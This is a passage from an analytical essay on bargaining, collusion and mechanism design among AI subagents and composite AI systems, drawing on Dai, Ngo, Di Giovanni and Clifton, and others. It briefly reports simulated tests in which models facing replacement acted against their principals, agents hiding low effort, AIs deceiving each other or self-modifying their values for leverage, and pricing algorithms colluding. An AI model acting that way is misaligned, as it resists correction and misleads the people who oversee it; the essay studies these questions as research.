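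Collusion matters more when subagents know some of the same things, because an outsider can then check one's report against the other's. Suppose the composite agent has a single item, and both subagents know that giving it up would cost them a total of c, which they share equally. A buyer values the item at 1 and knows only that c is uniform between 0 and 1. Its best offer to a unified agent is 1/2, which earns the buyer 1/4 on average and the agent 1/8. With two subagents, the buyer can ask each separately for c. If the reports match, it buys the item for that amount, and if they differ, it fines both. Each subagent does best to be honest if it expects the other to be. The buyer then earns 1/2 on average, and the subagents gain nothing.

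The subagents could defeat this scheme by agreeing to report 1 whatever c is. Neither would then have a reason to report anything else, so they wouldn't need a binding contract. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study a related setting, where agents with positively correlated types decide on a public good. They find that the mechanism's designer could reach the first-best without collusion, but the best mechanism that withstands collusion falls short of it. Che and Kim show that collusion doesn't make the outsider worse off in many other correlated cases, but they leave the case of two agents open.

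## Apply the test to AI systems

Private information weakens the second claim in Harris's version of the coherence argument, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility. Nobody can money-pump an owner and a buyer who can each refuse any change, yet the pair don't act like a single maximiser. They leave the item where it is whenever v exceeds c by less than 1/4, even when offered a small bonus to move it. An AI system with subagents like these could avoid every sure loss without becoming a single maximiser.

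It would also be harder to predict. A single maximiser gives the item to whichever use it values more. To predict what the owner and the buyer will do, we need to know both values, the bargaining rule and the equilibrium they have settled into.

### The pressure that remains

A system that misses gains can still fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two AI systems reinvest everything they earn. One is a single maximiser that captures every available gain and grows by 10% a year. The other consists of subagents that bargain as well as their private information allows. If all its opportunities are like the standard example, the second system captures 27/32 of the gains and grows by about 8.4% a year. It has half as much as the maximiser after 48 years and about a quarter as much after 100. No outsider has taken anything from it, and by then it is about 3,300 times richer than when it started.

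The gap matters if the two systems bid against each other for something scarce, because the divided one will get less and less of it. Otherwise, the divided system can keep growing indefinitely.

The gap is wider in less favourable cases, but Liu and colleagues proved that second-best bargaining secures at least half of the first-best gain. At exactly half, the divided system would grow by 5% a year, and its wealth relative to its rival would halve every 15 years. The gap would be much narrower with many subagents trading the same kind of item. In the standard example, merging into a single maximiser isn't worthwhile if building and running the merged agent uses up more than 5/32, or about 16%, of the gain it captures.

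Composite agents that can act without every subagent's consent are under more pressure, because outsiders can take what they already have, for example by bribing voters as in Dal Bó's model. But vetoes and enforceable fines protect against such bribes without merging the subagents, so this pressure doesn't particularly favour a single maximiser.

The essay *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably important to its competitiveness. It predicts that AIs will coordinate by combining their utility functions. An AI that lets people shut it down seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature might put it at a disadvantage. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could rely on AIs to respect human property because the AIs would use the same laws among themselves. The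 essay questions this because AIs that can merge would not need laws.

Both conclusions depend on merging being easy. AIs that can't verify one another's values would still need rules that give each of them a reason to take part and be honest, and those rules would resemble laws more than a merger.

### Merging into a single maximiser

In a 2008 post, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs may do better to merge than to trade. Trading has continuing costs, whereas merging AIs only need to verify, while building the new AI, that it will try to optimise the agreed utility function. He thought any society of AIs might therefore merge into one that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions.

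Dai soon found exceptions. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to do the same with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a merged AI would have an 81% chance of success with paperclips and an 80% chance with staples. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI, knowing this, would refuse to merge.

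Both AIs might agree to a merged AI that tosses a coin to decide which goal to pursue. But an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The AIs would therefore be agreeing to create an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory. Dai concludes that we shouldn't expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs.

In his other example, two AIs with different beliefs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the best alternative use of the dollar is worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Acting separately, each expects 2.7 from trying its guess. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

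An outsider could exploit this disagreement by selling each AI, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if that AI's guess is right. Both would buy, since each thinks its ticket is worth 90 cents. The outsider would collect $1.60 and pay out at most $1, because at most one guess can be right, so the two AIs would together lose at least 60 cents. The merged AI would buy neither ticket. The two AIs could also avoid losing money to the outsider by betting with each other instead. Conflicting beliefs give an outsider a sure profit that hidden values do not, because the owner and the buyer in the standard example start out agreeing on how likely each value is.

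### Ngo's coalitional agents

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who worked with Lee and Kondor on their theory of neural networks as pools of agents, proposed a broader theory called coalitional agency. He suggests thinking of any agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made up of smaller subagents.

Ngo began with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain conditions, if several expected-utility maximisers form a larger one, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every slice equally. A merged agent would give all the cake to whoever's utility had more weight. With equal weights, it wouldn't care how it divided the cake, so a tiny incentive could persuade it to take everything from one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would want to back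 out.

A commenter objected that two AIs would never settle for an inefficient merger, because they would agree on a better one instead. Their expected utilities must therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain without the other losing. To reach the frontier, the merged AI must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, possibly after a coin toss to choose the weights.

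Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions without consulting the other, their choices may not fit together, so the couple fall short of the frontier. They could reach it if one spouse made every decision and took the other's wishes into account. But the other would have to trust that spouse to keep considering those wishes without any remaining reason to. Each spouse may therefore prefer to keep some power, even if the result is less efficient. A merged agent also needs to know both sides' utilities, and if it has to ask, either side can lie.

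Lying can matter a lot in the standard example. Suppose the owner and the buyer hand the item to a new agent that gives it to whoever reports the higher value, tosses a coin to break ties, and makes no payments. Both would always report 1. The item would change hands half the time regardless of c and v, so the average gain would be zero, compared with 9/64 in the price-naming game. The owner would lose the item half the time without payment, so it would refuse to merge.

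Ngo concludes that agents in this position need a conception of rationality other than Pareto optimality. Holmstrom and Myerson's incentive efficiency already provides one. The commenter was describing the first-best frontier, which the AIs could reach if they knew each other's values, while Ngo's agents can reach only the second-best.

He proposes that a coalition should be an incentive-compatible decision procedure. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a computer science PhD student, objected that this requirement rules out very little. By the revelation principle, any mechanism becomes incentive compatible if we count the agents' strategies as part of it. This is true even of the double auction's worthless equilibrium, in which the owner and the buyer never trade. So incentive compatibility alone can't distinguish a well-functioning coalition from one that never agrees on anything.

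Sudhir would rather model coalitions as procedures that produce Pareto-efficient outcomes, and treat internal friction as something that makes a coalition less like an agent. One could measure how much like an agent a coalition is by the share of the first-best gain it captures, which is 84% for the price-naming game and zero for the worthless equilibrium. But a low share doesn't mean an outsider can take anything from the coalition.

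The procedure also has to resist outsiders. For choosing between values, Ngo favours random ballot voting, in which the group adopts the favourite option of a randomly drawn voter. Suppose three subagents would each lose 10 if an outsider's proposal passed. Under this rule, a yes vote always raises the chance of passing by a third, so the voter's expected loss from voting yes is 10/3 whatever the others do. The outsider can buy all three votes for just over 10 in total, and the subagents lose 30. The outsider pays far more than the 0.3 it would pay under majority rule, but still much less than the harm. If the proposal moves 10 from each subagent to the outsider, the outsider makes nearly 20 and can do the same again the next day. A coalition that decides this way can be money-pumped even if every subagent votes in its own interest, unless it also has vetoes or enforceable fines.

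### AIs that can prove what they want

Dai answered Ngo with a procedure he calls secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman. If A wants to prove its source code to B, the two jointly supervise the building of a new AI that runs this code. A then shuts down and hands over all its resources to the new AI. Another reply suggested that AIs might learn to verifiably reveal their internals whenever the other side agreed to do the same. They could then reach the first-best outcome, however skilled they were at deception.

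Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) prove a result of this kind in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that can read the other players' devices. The device determines its owner's action and which other players learn its owner's type. It can withhold the type but can't misstate it.

To reach a particular outcome, every player submits a device that works as follows:

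1. It discloses its owner's type to every player that submitted the matching device.
2. If all the devices match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome.
3. If one player submitted a different device, the others share their types among themselves, keep them from that player and choose the actions that punish it most.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome in which each type does at least as well as it would under punishment. Formally, every type tⱼ of player j must expect at least

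max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ].

Here t lists every player's type, t₋ⱼ lists the types of all players except j, uⱼ is player j's payoff, aⱼ is an action j might choose, and τ is the other players' punishment policy.

In the standard example, the harshest punishment is a refusal to trade, which leaves a gain of zero, so the condition is the same as voluntary participation. Payments still balance, but the outcome no longer has to be incentive compatible. An owner with a value of 0.5 can't claim 0.6, because the buyer's device trades only after reading the true value. The owner and the buyer could agree to trade whenever v exceeds c, at a price halfway between the two. With c at 0.5 and v at 0.7, the price would be 0.6.

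This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that neither side can prove its value. Without proof, a 0.5 owner would exaggerate unless efficient trade gave it an expected gain of at least 0.125. With proof, it cannot exaggerate, and its expected gain from the halfway price is 0.0625, twice what it expects from the price-naming game. The average total gain rises from 9/64 to 1/6, which eliminates the loss of 5/192 that is unavoidable without proof.

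Not every type benefits from the halfway price. An owner who values the item at 0 expects 0.281 from the price-naming game but only 0.25 after disclosure. If the alternative to disclosure is the game, owners with values below about 0.15 and buyers with values above about 0.85 would rather not disclose. Disclosure increases the total gains, so another way of dividing them could leave every type better off, but it might require payments even when the item doesn't change hands.

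Conditional disclosure matters when revealing one secret would also reveal another. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. One keeps secret both the strength of its army and the location of a weak point. If it let inspectors assess its army, the other country might accept a peaceful settlement, but the inspectors would also learn where to attack. If the other country thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, a country with a strong army keeps its secrets and the two go to war. A conditional device solves this by admitting inspectors only if the other country has committed not to use what they learn.

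The theorem also permits many inefficient outcomes, including never trading. It shows that the players can reach an efficient outcome but doesn't specify which one. They still have to agree on how to divide the gains, which is the problem Wentworth raised about Alice and Bob.

### Computer programs that check each other

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with exact matches. Di Giovanni and Clifton also construct a computer program that can cooperate with differently written programs. It runs the other programs to see whether they disclose their types and cooperate. If they do, it does the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so at each level of simulation, each has a small chance ε of disclosing or cooperating without checking. The design hides the level from the programs, because otherwise a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.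 A cheating program can still gain slightly from the unconditional steps, but if ε is 1%, its expected gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

Sharing source code may also let the other side read a secret from the code before disclosing its own. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules. Alternatively, each AI could send a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies would read one another's code but could not affect the outside world. They would report only what the devices allow them to disclose, and if one tried to report anything else, the box would delete its contents.

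Neural networks make this harder. Their commitments may be implicit in a huge number of parameters, and AIs that different developers trained separately may be unable to understand each other. Di Giovanni and Clifton think that learned strategies could replace parts of their program, but they leave open how to implement this. Ngo made a similar objection to secure joint construction. Two AIs can combine their utility functions if their source code contains them explicitly, but if each AI is an uninterpretable network, proving which network it is running doesn't prove what its goals are.

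More recently, Ondras argues in *Lean-Verified Handshake* that opaque language-model agents can't use existing commitment devices, because these either assume that agents can read each other's source code or exist only in theory. The paper proposes a wrapper that lets such agents make binding declarations that they will cooperate, and it checks the wrapper's properties in the proof assistant Lean. This addresses agents that defect even though they would all be better off cooperating. An owner and a buyer who could make such declarations would still need to find out whether v exceeds c.

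### Changing values before showing them

Ngo pointed out that even perfect proof of an AI's current values might not be enough. Suppose an AI says it should get more cake because it becomes very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie, but the AI could then modify itself to make the claim true, and prove it.

In the standard example, this brings back all of the unavoidable loss. Suppose the owner and the buyer can each freely change their own value before disclosing it, and they trade at the price halfway between their new values if the buyer's is higher. If each chooses the new value that best serves their original one, they face the same choices as in the price-naming game, with new values in place of prices. In the linear equilibrium, an owner changes a value of 0.5 to 0.583, and a buyer changes a value of 0.7 to 0.55. Both disclose their new values truthfully, and they don't trade.

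Even an outsider who knows everything can't profit from this failure, because in the price-naming game the modified owner now wants at least 0.583 and the modified buyer won't pay more than 0.55. If the owner and buyer still had their original values, the outsider could buy the item for 0.501 and sell it for 0.699. The gain of 0.2 that they missed exists only when measured by those original values.

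Dai suggested that AIs could infer each other's original values from historical records and simulations of how each was trained. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, since AIs of similar intelligence would put as much effort into deceiving each other as into detecting deception. The goals of an earlier version of an AI might be easier to identify, but a real change of goals since then can look the same as better concealment of the old ones.

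People could create the same problem when they choose the goals of AIs that bargain for them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that people often benefit from delegating bargaining to someone less desperate to reach an agreement. Human negotiators with exactly the right preferences are hard to find, but developers may be able to give AI agents almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone chooses their agent's preferences this way, the result could be a "race to the bottom" that destroys some of the gains from trade.

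### Who else can read the internals

Disclosure between subagents may also inform outsiders. In the standard example, this doesn't harm the sale if the owner and the buyer have already seen each other's values. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, they can trade at 0.6, leaving an outsider nothing to collect. An outsider profits when it can see both values but the owner and the buyer can't see each other's.

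Being readable does more harm when the composite agent deals with outsiders. The unified agent that sold two parts to an outside buyer expected to gain about 0.049, because the buyer didn't know the agent's costs. If the buyer can read those costs, it can offer just enough to cover them, and the agent gains almost nothing.

Subagents that let each other read their internals gain 0.026 on average each time they bargain over an item. If outsiders can then read them too, the subagents lose 0.049 each time they have a chance to sell both parts. Disclosure therefore makes them worse off if they get more than about one such chance for every two internal bargains. These sales would be voluntary, so a readable agent would lose future profits but not what it already had. The secure box could protect it if outsiders couldn't see what the copies reported to the original AIs.

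### Systems built from several agents

Some AI systems are built as composites. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. They are concerned with legal liability, which requires identifying the AI that caused a harm. Judging whether a system has been exploited similarly requires deciding what counts as part of it. If a broker buys an item from one subagent for 0.55 and sells it to another for 0.65, the 0.10 profit goes to an outsider only if the broker isn't part of the system.

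Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which a supervisor divides a task among language-model agents and combines their answers. They identify three sources of private information:

- Each agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at one time, and the supervisor doesn't see everything in it.
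- The supervisor can't work out an agent's policy from its parameters.
- The agent may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all.

Private information doesn't cause bargaining failures by itself. If all the agents want the same thing, they have no reason to exaggerate, and the only problem is how to share what they know. Rauba and colleagues argue that goals can conflict, citing simulated tests in which models under threat of replacement acted against the people they were supposed to serve. They also point out that an agent can hide what it does as well as what it knows, such as how little effort it made. The standard example leaves this problem out.

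Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each side can refuse to take part, but the designer of such a system could use a supervisor that doesn't give its agents that choice. The supervisor could then reach the first-best by imposing the binding contract that some owners and buyers would leave if they could. The agents would need to care about whatever the contract uses for payment, which might be a share of computing time.

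A designer could take away the agents' right to refuse internal trades by imposing the internal contract, and still protect them from outsiders by requiring every agent's approval for outside deals. The danger comes when a supervisor combines its agents' answers by majority vote and outsiders can influence the votes. If the agents have interests of their own and respond to payments, an outsider could use Dal Bó's scheme to harm them all very cheaply.

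Hadfield and Koh report a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which language models' behaviour qualitatively matched the theory of a game where two players take turns making offers. In the basic version of that game, each player knows what an agreement is worth to the other, so the result is little evidence about bargaining when those values are hidden. Di Giovanni and Clifton cite an older experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which the negotiators did have private information. An agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach an agreement with people more often than a model trained to imitate human negotiators. This is some reason to expect that training an agent to bargain harder will cause more missed gains.

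AI agents can also avoid competing with one another. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and one study that found the same in a real market. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms give up too early on strategies that would have led to more competition. Subagents that behaved this way could earn more from an outside buyer who needed only one of them. These studies concern agents on the same side of a market, and don't show that an owner and a buyer would agree on a sale.

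None of these studies measured what an outsider could earn from a failed bargain, but an experiment based on the standard example could easily do so. Two language-model agents would receive random values for c and v and play the price-naming game. After each failure, a third agent that hadn't seen the values would offer to buy the item at 0.458 and sell it at 0.542. If the first two agents played the linear equilibrium and didn't expect these offers, the third would, on average, complete a deal in 1 of 72 rounds and earn 1/864 per round. About 7,100 rounds would estimate this profit with a standard error of 10%. A much higher profit would suggest that the agents had bargained badly. The experimenter could then announce the offers in advance and see whether the agents bargained harder, as theory predicts.

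### Single models

Whether a single language model contains subagents is a hypothesis. Lee and colleagues describe one way to model such subagents. Suppose subagent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ. The whole network then gives each outcome a probability proportional to

P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

A subagent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. This fits how language models turn scores into probabilities, because adding scores multiplies probabilities.

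But Lee and colleagues also prove that any network output in which every outcome has positive probability can be split into any number of different subagents. Suppose a model gives two answers a 50% chance each. Two equally weighted subagents could produce this output if one favoured the first answer 80 to 20 and the other favoured the second by the same margin. They would produce the same output if each favoured its answer 99 to 1. We therefore can't tell from the output how strongly the subagents disagree, or whether there are any.

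This model doesn't include bargaining either. Each subagent contributes its probabilities, and the formula combines them. The Myerson-Satterthwaite loss could arise inside a network only if one part had information that the others couldn't read, goals that conflicted with theirs and some way to gain by misreporting. Ngo says that subagents of this kind share access to many facts and experiences. A commenter on his proposal argued that parts of a living creature succeed or fail together, so evolution favours cooperation between them. The commenter suggested that training a model as a single unit may have a similar effect.

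Researchers can study a model's preferences without settling whether it has subagents. Hadfield and Koh cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that the behaviour of current language models was consistent with maximising expected utility. But they also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenged the idea that these models have stable preferences that developers can steer. Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence insufficient even for those models, and warn that it may not apply to later ones.

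Unstable preferences would be more dangerous than hidden ones. *A Taxonomy of Barriers to Trading with Early Misaligned AIs* describes AIs that act as if their goals differ across prompts, instances or times. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B under one prompt and B to A under another, and will pay $1 to switch to its preferred supplier. An outsider who controls the prompts and collects the fees could make it switch back and forth. After ten switches, the agent would have its original supplier and $10 less. This money pump works even if the model has no subagents.

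The agent could protect itself by keeping a record of its past trades. Thornley's Caprice Rule also depends on such a record, because an agent that has forgotten an option it turned down can't know to avoid choosing something worse. The essay on barriers to trade argues that some very simple deals with an AI could work even if its values are inconsistent.

The other checks are also affected if developers can measure and change a model's preferences. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose estimating a language model's preferences from games with real incentives, then retraining the model to fit a formal utility function. They report that this changed a frontier model's measured preferences and improved its safety behaviour outside the training situations. Such retraining could make a model more consistent and so harder to money-pump, but a developer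 could also use it to turn a bargaining agent with a value of 0.5 into one with a value of 0.583. An outsider with access to the model could use the same games to estimate how much the model would pay.
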